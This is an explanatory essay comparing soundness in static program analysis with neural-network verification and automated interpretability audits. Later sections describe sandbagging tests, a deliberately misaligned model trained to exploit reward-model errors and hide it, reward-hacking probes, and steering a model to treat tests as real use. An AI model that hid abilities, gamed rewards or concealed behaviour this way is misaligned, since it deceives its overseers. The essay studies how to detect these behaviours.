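Astrée rejects programs that use features it doesn't support. If a general-purpose analyser did the same, it would reject most of the programs its users want to check, so designers usually let it ignore the difficult features. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues said they knew of no realistic whole-program analyser without such deliberate gaps (*In Defense of Soundiness*, 2015).

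JavaScript's `eval` function is hard to analyse soundly because it runs text as code, and the text may not exist until the program runs. To be sound, an analyser would have to assume that the call could change any variable it can reach and call any function. After the first `eval`, the analyser could rule out hardly anything, so it would raise alarms nearly everywhere. Tracking huge sets of possible values would also slow it down. Many analysers therefore treat `eval` as if it did nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance. Java analysers often do something similar with reflection, which lets a running program choose code by name.

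Livshits and colleagues call an analyser "soundy" if it over-approximates most of a language but deliberately under-approximates a few features that experts know are difficult to analyse. They accept these gaps, since a tool for finding bugs or completing code can be useful without being sound, but they object when researchers leave them unmentioned or mention them only in passing, because readers then mistake the results for guarantees. They ask researchers to name the features that an analysis ignores and to measure how much those omissions matter for the programs they test.

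The measurement is necessary because a named gap can still be very large. An analysis that is "sound except for `eval`" guarantees little if, as they say, nearly every large JavaScript program uses `eval`. For C and C++, they asked experts for a reliable survey of how often programs use dangerous features, and nobody could point to one.

Interpretability tools have similar gaps. For example, several AuditBench tools rely on 50 generic prompts. Auditors can easily report this gap, but finding out how much of the model's behaviour it excludes is much harder.

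### Testing the claim of soundness

The US standards agency NIST has tested whether tools that claim to be sound actually are. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black, 2019) lists three conditions: the tool's makers claim that it is sound, it gives findings for at least 75% of the relevant places in the code, and all its findings are correct. An earlier round, described in NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, required findings for only 60% of them.

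NIST uses "sound" as logicians do, to describe a tool whose findings are all correct. In the earlier round, a tool could qualify by reporting either places in the code with faults or places without them, so a pass means little unless we know which kind it reports.

The test programs came from Juliet, a collection of C programs of about 200 lines each. Every program has one faulty function and one or more correct versions of it. NIST compared 46,651 warnings with a list of 19,142 known faults. Two tools passed, Astrée and the open-source C analyser Frama-C. AbsInt, which sells Astrée, announced that the tool had reported all 18,954 faults in the 28 sets of programs it analysed.

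The 18,954 faults on which Astrée scored perfectly aren't a random sample of the faults in real programs, because people wrote the test programs to contain textbook errors. If they were, the score would show with 95% confidence that Astrée misses fewer than one in 6,300. The tools' makers also helped NIST configure the tools, and an ordinary user may not configure them so well. Such help is normal, because the C standard uses the term "implementation-defined" almost 200 times and someone has to settle each relevant case. Few tools took part. TrustInSoft's *Frama-C Technology Meets NIST High Assurance Standards* (2016) describes Frama-C's technology as the only entrant in the earlier round, and Frama-C's *SATE VI Workshop* (2019) reports at least four in the later one.

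The exercise also turned up thousands of errors in NIST's own list of known faults. A less strict test might have counted these as mistakes by the tools. But one wrong finding would have disqualified a tool, so whenever a tool and the list disagreed, it mattered which was right. NIST also found several systematic mistakes in the test programs. If there were this many errors with 200-line programs whose faults had been inserted deliberately, it is reasonable to expect at least as many in lists of what a language model has learned.

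### How many faults do bug-finders find?

Most programmers use tools that are not claimed to be sound, and several studies have measured how much these tools miss. In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) ran three popular analysers, Google's Error Prone, Facebook's Infer and SpotBugs, on code containing 594 real bugs from 15 Java projects. They checked by hand whether each candidate warning described the actual bug. Together, the three tools found 27 of the bugs, or 4.5%.

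Most of the missed bugs that Habib and Pradel examined were specific to the program, such as an algorithm that gave the wrong answer in an unusual case. No general rule describes such a bug. A sound analyser for run-time errors would also miss most of them and still be sound, because a wrong answer is not a run-time error.

The figure probably understates how useful the tools are, because the collection contains only bugs that developers recorded and fixed after the code had entered the project. It omits mistakes that programmers found with an analyser and corrected before then.

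Detection rates are higher for security faults in C. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers for Vulnerability Detection* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free analysers and one commercial one on 27 programs with 192 known vulnerabilities. The analysers missed between 47% and 80% of the vulnerabilities. Combining several analysers reduced this to between 30% and 69%, but increased the share of functions flagged by 15 percentage points.

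Such studies get different results partly because they count different things as a detection. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, looked at 815 code changes that had contributed to vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects. A single tool could produce a warning in the vulnerable function for 52% of the changes, but at least 76% of the warnings in those functions were unrelated to the vulnerability. A reviewer who followed an unrelated warning would be looking at the right function, but might fix something harmless and miss the vulnerability.

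Static analysers miss many vulnerabilities because nobody has specified which functions bring in untrusted data and which are dangerous when given that data. *IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) used a language model to supply this information. Of 120 known vulnerabilities in Java projects, the analyser CodeQL found 27 by itself. IRIS, which combined CodeQL with GPT-4, found 55, and a slightly smaller share of its reports were false alarms.

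The detection rates in these studies range from under 5% to about 70%. Each was measured for one kind of fault, one set of programs and one definition of success, so none is a general detection rate for static analysis.

### Why analysers missed Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a fault in OpenSSL, a library that encrypted much of the world's web traffic. It had been in released versions for two years when researchers disclosed it in April 2014. The faulty code handled "heartbeat" messages, with which one computer checks that another is still connected. The sender transmits some text and states its length, and the receiver sends the same text back. These are the important lines, with comments added:

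```c
n2s(p, payload);         /* read the stated length */
pl = p;                  /* the text starts here */
memcpy(bp, pl, payload); /* copy that many bytes */
```

The code did not check whether the text was as long as the sender had stated. An attacker could send a single byte, state a length of about 64,000 bytes, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which could include passwords and private keys.

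To recognise the fault, an analyser has to work out that an attacker controls `payload` and that the text may be shorter than that value. In *On Detecting Heartbleed with Static Analysis* (2014), Andy Chou, a co-founder of the analysis company Coverity, explained that its tool raised no alarm because it could not infer the data's source from the `n2s` operation. The operation assembles a number from two bytes, but nothing about it indicated that those bytes came from the network. Kupsch and Miller's *Why Do Software Assurance Tools Have Problems Finding Bugs Like Heartbleed?* (2014) identified further obstacles, including heavy use of pointers and a complicated path from where the program reserves the memory to where it copies the data.

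A tool could have caught Heartbleed by warning about every copy whose length it couldn't prove safe. In a large C library, this would have produced a huge number of warnings, most of them false, and developers tend to stop reading long lists of mostly false warnings. Astrée avoided this problem on Airbus code partly because that code never allocated memory while running, but OpenSSL does so constantly.

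Programs often rearrange the bytes of a number that arrives from a network, so Coverity added a rule that treats such rearranged numbers as untrusted. With this rule, the tool found Heartbleed. But the company thought of the rule after the fault was public, so the success shows little about how well the tool would find the next unknown fault. The classifier that recognised the date trigger in a language model's activations had a similar advantage, since the researchers already knew there was a trigger.

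### Proving that a fault is real

A tool that misses faults can still give a guarantee about the ones it reports. Peter O'Hearn (2019) worked out a theory of such guarantees in *Incorrectness Logic*. It reverses an older logic by Tony Hoare for proving programs correct. Let p and q be sets of states, where a state records the values of all variables, and let post(p) be the set of states that a piece of code can reach when it starts in p. The two logics prove:

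- Hoare: post(p) ⊆ q, so every result is in q.
- O'Hearn: q ⊆ post(p), so everything in q is a possible result.

Suppose the code is y = x·x, and x can be any integer. In Hoare's logic we can prove that y is never negative. In O'Hearn's logic we can't take "y is not negative" as q, because that includes y = 2, and 2 is not the square of any integer. But we can take "x = 3 and y = 9", which the code can reach. If the next line divides by y − 9, we have proved that the program can divide by zero, without considering any other value of x.

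An analyser based on this logic can save work by ignoring one branch of an `if` or stopping after three passes through a loop, either of which would make a verifier unsound. The states it keeps are still reachable, so these shortcuts cause no false alarms, but the analyser can miss faults. An audit that reports a hidden behaviour only when it has a prompt that triggers the behaviour likewise guarantees no false alarms but can miss hidden behaviours.

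O'Hearn's interest in such guarantees came partly from RacerD, a tool for finding data races in Java programs at Facebook. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them changes it. *RacerD* (Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues, 2018) reported that developers had fixed, before the code reached users, more than 2,500 problems that the tool found. RacerD was neither sound nor complete, yet developers found its reports very accurate.

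Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2019) offered an explanation in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector*. They proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool never reports a race that cannot happen. One assumption is that every branch in the program can go either way, so the tool may report an impossible race if it lies behind a condition that is never true. They describe the analysis as an under-approximation of an over-approximation, meaning that it finds only some of the races in a slightly more permissive version of the program. A guarantee that all reports are real therefore depends on assumptions, just as a guarantee of soundness does.

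Le, Raad and colleagues (2022) later used O'Hearn's approach in a tool called Pulse-X, which they describe in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*. Pulse-X can prove that a function that divides by its argument fails when it receives 0, but the program may never pass it 0. Le and colleagues call this a latent error, and Pulse-X reports it only if it finds a caller that triggers the error regardless of the circumstances. They ran Pulse-X on OpenSSL and found 15 previously unknown bugs, which the maintainers have since fixed, but the tool doesn't estimate how many remain.

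## Can a neural network be proved safe in the way a program can?

Small neural networks can be proved to satisfy precisely stated properties, as programs can. At a public competition in 2026, the best tool proved nearly 2,000 such properties, using refinements of the interval arithmetic that Astrée applies to flight-control code. Nobody has a comparable proof about a large language model, partly because of the model's size and partly because there is no precise specification to prove.

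### Ranges inside a network

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1, two ReLU units and an output y:

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, −x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. Suppose we want to prove the weaker claim that y is at most 1.5. Interval propagation starts with the range of x and computes the range of each layer in turn. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so h1 and h2 each lie in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the proof fails. The analysis doesn't track the fact that h1 and h2 are never positive at the same time, much as it didn't track the connection between the two occurrences of x in x − x.

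Splitting the input at 0 recovers that fact. If x is in [−1, 0], then h1 is 0 and h2 is in [0, 1], so y is in [0, 1]. If x is in [0, 1], then h2 is 0 and h1 is in [0, 1], so y is again in [0, 1]. The two cases cover every input, which proves the claim.

Splitting becomes impractical when there are many inputs. Suppose a network adds up the absolute values of n inputs in this way, and we want to prove the total is at most 1.5n. Without splitting, the bound is 2n. Each input that the verifier splits at 0 lowers the bound by 1, so it has to split half of them, and each split doubles the number of cases. For 100 inputs, that makes 2^50, or about 10^15, cases. A person would notice that these inputs never interact and deal with them one at a time, but a trained network's layers mix its inputs together. Because the general problem is NP-complete, we shouldn't expect any method to avoid this growth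 on every network.

Current verifiers need far fewer splits because they keep track of more than two numbers per unit. If z is in [−1, 1], the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both units gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

The x cancels, and the verifier gets the exact bound without splitting anything. A second line, whose slope the verifier can choose, bounds each unit from below. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, improves its bounds by gradient ascent, the kind of numerical optimisation also used to train networks. The tool then splits cases only where the bounds are still too loose, and handles them on a graphics processor.

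Other tools use zonotopes, which represent each value as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, so a symbol that occurs in two values can cancel when those values are combined. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that tools have to limit the number of symbols to stay fast, which reduces their precision somewhat.

### What verifiers have proved

Each task in the competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. In the main track of 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The main track grew from eight teams and 16 sets of tasks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to eleven teams and 24 sets in 2026.

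The following table shows four of the sets that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ten rules about the turn advice |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | Same label throughout a box of sentence encodings |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
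| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From one pixel to 150,528 | Same label after the pixel changes |

Katz and colleagues studied the collision-avoidance networks in 2017. Some of their original runs took days, and the competition now allows about two minutes per property.

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as VGGNet-16, and most companies don't publish the figure for their strongest models today. Even this comparison overstates what the verifiers can do. There were only 18 VGGNet-16 tasks, and some of them let just one pixel vary, which leaves most of the network's behaviour unchecked. The vision transformers are closer in design to a language model, but the people who set the task had to cut them down to two or three layers and replace one of the standard components to make them verifiable. The resulting models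 label only about 60% of images correctly.

Most of these proofs also cover only inputs close to one particular input. A verifier that proves small changes to one photograph never alter its label must start again for the next photograph. Some proofs do cover every state a system can be in, but they are for controllers with two to six inputs.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One image classifier in the competition classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and for 66.0% the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 per pixel value altered the label. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even for such networks, α,β-CROWN failed to finish on 2,994 of 60,000 properties within the limit of 1,000 seconds each.

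### When the proof is wrong

Verifiers have bugs, as did the analysers that Klinger and colleagues tested. These bugs are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer for most difficult tasks, so a reported proof looks fine if no other tool finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (2024) avoids this problem by training networks to have counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. A verifier that reports a proof for one of these networks must be wrong. The benchmark revealed bugs in three well-established verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and a 2023 version of Marabou. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues constructed tasks whose answers can be derived mathematically. They found another bug in a popular verifier and several problems with numerical tolerances.

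Tolerances also caused problems in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits very slightly, to allow for rounding. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. The 2026 rules no longer allow an input to fall outside its limits.

One remedy for bugs in a verifier is to make it output a certificate that a much simpler program can check. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker inside a theorem prover and proved the checker sound. The competition's organisers want to require certificates eventually but don't yet.

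Even a proof without errors can fail to hold for the deployed network. Verifiers usually treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers round after every step, so the result depends on the order of the steps. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier can correctly bound the real-number result without bounding the computed one. They also built networks that behave well in exact arithmetic but badly on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

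Rounding matters less for Astrée, because flight-control code fixes the order of its additions and the analysis allows for rounding. Large networks run on parallel hardware that may add numbers in a different order each time. Verifiers can check the code that runs a network instead of the idealised function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) offers test problems for this, but its largest network has about 170,000 parameters.

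### A sound test for a hidden ability

Robustness to small pixel changes is far from what most auditors of language models worry about. *AI Safety via Static Analysis* (2026), by the programmer Gélineau (who blogs as gelisam), applies range analysis to a question closer to their concerns, whether a model is sandbagging (hiding an ability during tests).

In the first of two demonstrations Gélineau built, a small network learns a task almost perfectly, and its few mistakes appear in different places on a grid of inputs after each training run. The property to be proved is that no mistake lies in the top row. The verifier treats the row as a range of inputs and checks that every output in the resulting range is correct. This takes time proportional to the number of weights, whereas finding the individual mistakes would take exponential time.

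The second demonstration concerns a network that adds numbers. Each column of the grid is a set of numbers to add, and each row is a context, either a test or real use. A sandbagging model gets some sums wrong in tests but can do them all in real use, so at least one row has no mistakes. Gélineau therefore counts a model as honest if every row has a mistake. Proving this directly would be difficult because the mistakes could be anywhere, so the verifier looks for a column in which every answer is wrong. If it finds one, every row must contain a mistake, and the model is honest by this definition. An honest model with no such column fails verification, which is a false alarm, but a model that is sandbagging by this definition never passes.

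The definition has a gap, though. Suppose a model always gets 2 + 2 wrong. It gets every other sum right in real use, but gets half of its sums wrong in tests. The column for 2 + 2 is wrong throughout, so the model passes, although it is plainly hiding most of its ability. The proof is valid, but the formula that defines "honest" is flawed. A better formula might compare error rates between contexts, but a verifier would then have to count mistakes, which is much harder than checking one column.

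Gélineau also reports that retraining a model until the verifier accepts it doesn't work, and that the demonstrations needed a modified training algorithm. Attention layers are a bigger obstacle for language models because they make the computed ranges "uselessly wide".

### Why attention is difficult

An attention step takes a weighted average over positions in the text. It computes the weights by multiplying pairs of vectors that both depend on the input, then applying softmax, a function that turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. According to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), these products and the softmax make transformers harder to verify than older networks.

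*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the information lost by using intervals. Suppose three weights must add up to 1, and the analysis finds that they lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The first and third weights total at least 0.7, so the second can't exceed 0.3, and the first is always the largest. The intervals alone would allow the first two to both be 0.5.

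Their method keeps track of this constraint, and they used it to check published claims about GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in its first layer that respond to repeated words. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each head's main target stays the same under small changes to the numbers that encode the prompt. With the smallest changes they tried, they could prove this for one head on all 60 prompts and for the other on only one. (A failed proof doesn't show that the head's target moves, because the bounds may be too loose.)

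This is a proof about the internals of a language model, but it covers only a very small region around the original prompt. By the paper's calibration, even changes two to four times as large as those the proof covers reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest token replacement, so the region contains no other actual prompt. For deeper layers, the method estimates the error from samples and multiplies it by a safety factor, so those results are strong evidence but not quite proofs.

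### Shorter proofs from understanding

Verifiers like α,β-CROWN don't require an explanation of how a network works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an explanation can reduce the computation needed for proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average.

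Gross and colleagues wanted to prove a lower bound on this accuracy without trying every input. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given any model of this design, returns a number no higher than the model's true accuracy. The second is a run of that program on one model's weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A program that always returns 0 gives a very short proof but a useless bound, while one that tries every input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof enormously long.

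To find something in between, they first worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so a number that is 10 larger than another gets over 200,000 times the weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

Their 102 proof strategies differ in how much of this knowledge they use. The first shortcut depends on attention being a weighted average. Call a sequence simple if it contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. If the model is right on every simple sequence, it is also right on sequences that mix several other values. The program therefore checks only the simple sequences and counts an input as wrong if any simple sequence related to it fails.

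Even shorter proofs never consider three numbers together. When the other numbers are well below the largest, the head gives them so little weight that the program can assume the worst about them without weakening the bound much. The program also has to find the minimum of sums like f(a, b) + g(b, c) without trying all combinations of a, b and c. Minimising f and g separately gives a valid lower bound, but it may be too low because f and g can use different values of b, which is the x − x problem again. If g depends mainly on b, the program can average g over c and add that average to f, leaving only a small remainder to minimise separately.

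| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy, average over models |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only simple sequences | about 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time, with averaging | about 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Two numbers at a time, without averaging | about 2^21 | 34.9% |

Checking only the simple sequences makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. Understanding the model helps because it identifies details that can't change the answer, so one calculation can cover all the cases that differ only in those details. The parts of the proofs that Gross and colleagues couldn't shorten seemed to correspond to the parts of the model they didn't understand. They also found that proofs of the same length gave better bounds when a model's attention scores more closely fitted the simple pattern of larger numbers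 getting more attention. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model.

Whether this can work for bigger models depends largely on what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. An explanation never fits a network exactly, and a proof has to assume that the leftover errors combine in the worst way. When they approximated three matrices separately and then multiplied the approximations, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. This happened within a single attention head, and a language model has dozens of layers with many heads in each. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. If that is right, better interpretability alone won't give short proofs for large models.

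An average is also the wrong target for an auditor looking for a rare trigger. A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% allows almost 790,000 failures among the 16.8 million inputs, and any of them could be a planted behaviour.

Gross and colleagues needed people to explain the model first. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to search for the explanation. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the outputs on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require a match on every input z in a continuous region Z:

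‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the circuit with everything else fixed, and δ is the largest difference allowed. They place the network and the circuit side by side with the same input, and α,β-CROWN tries to bound the difference. Their algorithm removes components one at a time, and a removal stands only if the verifier can still prove the match. In their experiments on image classifiers, the circuits they found were much more robust than those from standard methods.

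A proved circuit may not be the only one that produces a given behaviour. In a toy example from the same paper, six components combine to output x2. One computes x2 by itself. Two others compute x1 and "x1 XOR x2", and combining those with XOR also gives x2. Either circuit matches the network exactly, and the two share no components. Disabling one proved circuit may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

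### Who writes the specification?

Blanchet and colleagues took most of their specification from the rules of C. For a neural network, someone has to write the specification, and the proof covers only what they write. One set of tasks in the competition shows that a specification can leave out much of the original requirement. Recent European legislation requires a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human when a user asks. To verify part of this, the people who set the task took sentences in which users ask that question, generated paraphrases, and had a language model encode each one as a list of numbers. They then found the smallest box containing each group of encodings. The verifier has to show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

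A successful proof doesn't cover a paraphrase whose encoding falls outside the box, the language model that produced the encodings, or the answer the chatbot then gives. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide a complete argument into three proofs: one about the environment, one about the translation between the real world and the network's numbers, and one about the network itself. Verifiers supply only the proof about the network. Engineers can describe an aircraft controller's environment with equations of motion, but nobody has equations for how a paragraph of text affects its reader.

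In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) aim to address all three. They propose that developers of powerful AI systems provide a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world), a safety specification stating which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, so it needn't be absolute. They argue that tests can't rule out rare failures, and that this may be unacceptable if one failure would be catastrophic. Proofs also have the advantage that a small trusted program can check them, even if the system that found them isn't trustworthy.

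Critics can accept all of this and still argue that such guarantees are out of reach for language models in general use. The proof depends on what the world model includes. If the world model left out the possibility of persuading an operator, there could be a valid proof of safety for a system that is in fact dangerous. The evidence from verification so far mostly supports the critics. The best proofs about GPT-2 don't extend to a second prompt, and worst-case errors in a single attention head were enough to make a bound useless.

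The proposal looks much stronger when the proof is about something the model produces. If a language model writes a sorting program together with a proof that it sorts correctly, nobody has to verify the language model. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark suggests that we use the most powerful networks only to learn algorithms, then extract those algorithms into verified software and deploy that software instead. He conjectures that more intelligent systems will be able to express a larger share of what they know as code. This could work well for controllers and other software with a clear specification. It is much less clear what a verified medical advice system would be, because the hard part is stating what good advice is.

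### Has AI made these proofs cheaper?

AI has made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers spent two months having the coding agent Claude Code write Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 tasks in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers did not list it among the tools with incorrect results. But Vibecheck combines largely the same techniques as other leading verifiers, so it faces the same growth in the number of cases, and each proof is about as hard as before.

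AI systems can also write formal proofs, which a program such as Lean then checks line by line. This has yet to help much with trained networks. According to the Topos Institute slides, proving a network's properties in an interactive theorem prover is infeasible because networks are massive and have no parts with a clear meaning. A proof about software usually goes function by function, which isn't possible for a network unless interpretability finds similar units in it. But the tools are improving. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) made it possible to define, run and verify a network inside Lean, instead of using separate programs for the network and the proof.

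*Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) shows that automated proof can determine exactly how many attention heads a one-layer transformer needs to compute certain yes-or-no functions. The theorem is about what the architecture can represent, not about the weights of any trained model. Lean checked every proof, but a human expert still had to check that each formal statement meant what the researchers intended.

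## How does an automated interpretability audit reach its findings?

An automated audit can handle language models far too large for any verifier because it doesn't cover every input. An investigator agent tries some prompts, reads some activations, forms a hypothesis, tests it and writes a report. The agent can miss a fault at any of these steps, so the audit as a whole can't be sound, but it can still establish that a particular fault exists.

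### One audit, step by step

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports such audits on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so. The investigator agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of the model's odd behaviours. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no information about the earlier paper that describes this model.

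The agent starts by choosing inputs. In a typical successful run, it gets the model to do something odd, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. This step under-approximates the model's behaviour, since an agent that never mentions food won't discover that the model adds chocolate to recipes.

The agent then reads activations. A model produces a vector for every token in each of its dozens of layers, but a tool usually reads only one layer. The choice of layer made a large difference here. A tool trained just before the model's midpoint produced text about errors in reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through produced only individual habits. If the agent could work with the raw numbers, this step would be another under-approximation. But it needs a tool to translate them, and the translation can omit something that is there or add something that isn't, so the step is neither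 an over- nor an under-approximation.

The same is true of forming a hypothesis. "The model exploits errors in reward models" covers prompts that nobody has tried, and it may be too broad or too narrow. The agent's expectations also matter. Some agents that could search the model's training data did better with only the data from the first training stage than with all of it. Given all of it, they mostly searched the later stages, apparently because they expected the cause to be there, and missed the invented study. Vague hypotheses are also a problem. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) lists questions that an overseer would like to ask, such as whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, and wants an AI assistant to turn each into a testable criterion before collecting any data.

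The agent can test a hypothesis with new prompts, which is again an under-approximation and can produce a witness. Or it can change the activations and observe the output. Such an intervention may put the model into an internal state that no prompt would produce, much as a programmer can use a debugger to set z to 0 in a program that never passes 0. The resulting behaviour may therefore be impossible in normal use. The agent also tries only a few interventions, so it doesn't cover all the real states.

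Finally, the agent summarizes its work in a report, and can leave out or overstate something. In these experiments another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the report named the right cause. Under an earlier version of its instructions, the judge gave too little credit for evidence from the audited model's internals, so the researchers revised the instructions until its verdicts matched their own on 22 reports.

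For an audit to be sound, every step would have to over-approximate, because later steps don't recover a behaviour that an earlier step loses. A witness, such as a prompt that reliably makes the model add chocolate to an omelette, is enough to show that a fault exists. But no single prompt can prove the cause the agent was looking for, because that is a claim about what the model has learned and why it acts as it does.

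### Probes and steering

The simplest white-box tool is the linear probe, a formula that turns an activation h into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Researchers collect activations from examples with and without some property, then fit the vector w and the number b so that p is high for the first group and low for the second. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. A probe needs so little computation that it can run constantly while the model works.

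The product w·h measures only how far h extends in the direction of w, so two activations that differ only at right angles to w get the same score. A low score therefore shows only that the activation doesn't resemble the positive examples in this one respect. The property may still be present in another form. Somebody also has to think of the property and find examples of it before they can build a probe.

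In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons as detectors, which avoided the need for labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on examples.

Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour. The auditor replaces h with

h + αv

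where v is the direction and α sets the strength. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic computed v as the difference between the activations on a prompt stating that the model was being tested and those on a similar control prompt. Subtracting v should make the model treat a test more like real use, so auditors can see whether it then behaves worse. In a talk on similar work with an earlier Claude Sonnet model, Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, noted that simple steering had been more effective than more complex methods.

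If adding v changes the output, the model's later layers respond to that direction. If the output doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret, because the auditor may have steered at the wrong layer or too weakly, or the model may store the same information elsewhere.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors start from a property that the auditor already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves, and writes each activation as

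h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + ε

The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary's features, and the numbers f₁ to fₙ are their strengths, most of which are zero for any one activation. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of h that the features don't explain. Training makes ε small on average while keeping the number of active features low.

A dictionary's error can be small and still contain what the auditor is looking for. Suppose an activation is (10, 1), where the first number encodes the topic of the text and the second a secret trigger. A dictionary with a feature for the topic but none for the trigger accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the activation's squared length, and leaves an error of (0, 1), which contains the whole trigger. The model's later layers might ignore the topic and act on the trigger alone. To rule this out, an auditor would have to assume the worst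 case for every error ε, and in the proofs by Gross and colleagues such assumptions soon made the bounds useless.

A sparse autoencoder tends to learn features that are common in its training text, so it may lack a feature for a hidden behaviour that involves a rare concept. In the audits of the chocolate-loving model, sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for errors in reward models, and they didn't reliably help the agent. Earlier auditors had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, including the documents about the invented study. An auditor without that data can't count on the sparse autoencoder having the right feature.

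Even a perfect dictionary would need labels, because each feature is a list of numbers. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* points out that a dictionary can have millions of features. People can't label that many, so language models do it instead. The models typically look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those texts have in common.

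Marin-Llobet and Ferrando show how a guessed label can be wrong. One feature was labeled as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but it responded mainly to informal French. An auditor who searched the labels for "French" would have missed it. Their agent corrected the label by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then revising the label where these predictions failed. With the two stronger language models they tried, a revised label was better than the original for about 80% of features. The agent also flags features that no single label fits, such as one that seemed to respond to technical scientific writing as well as to code and equations.

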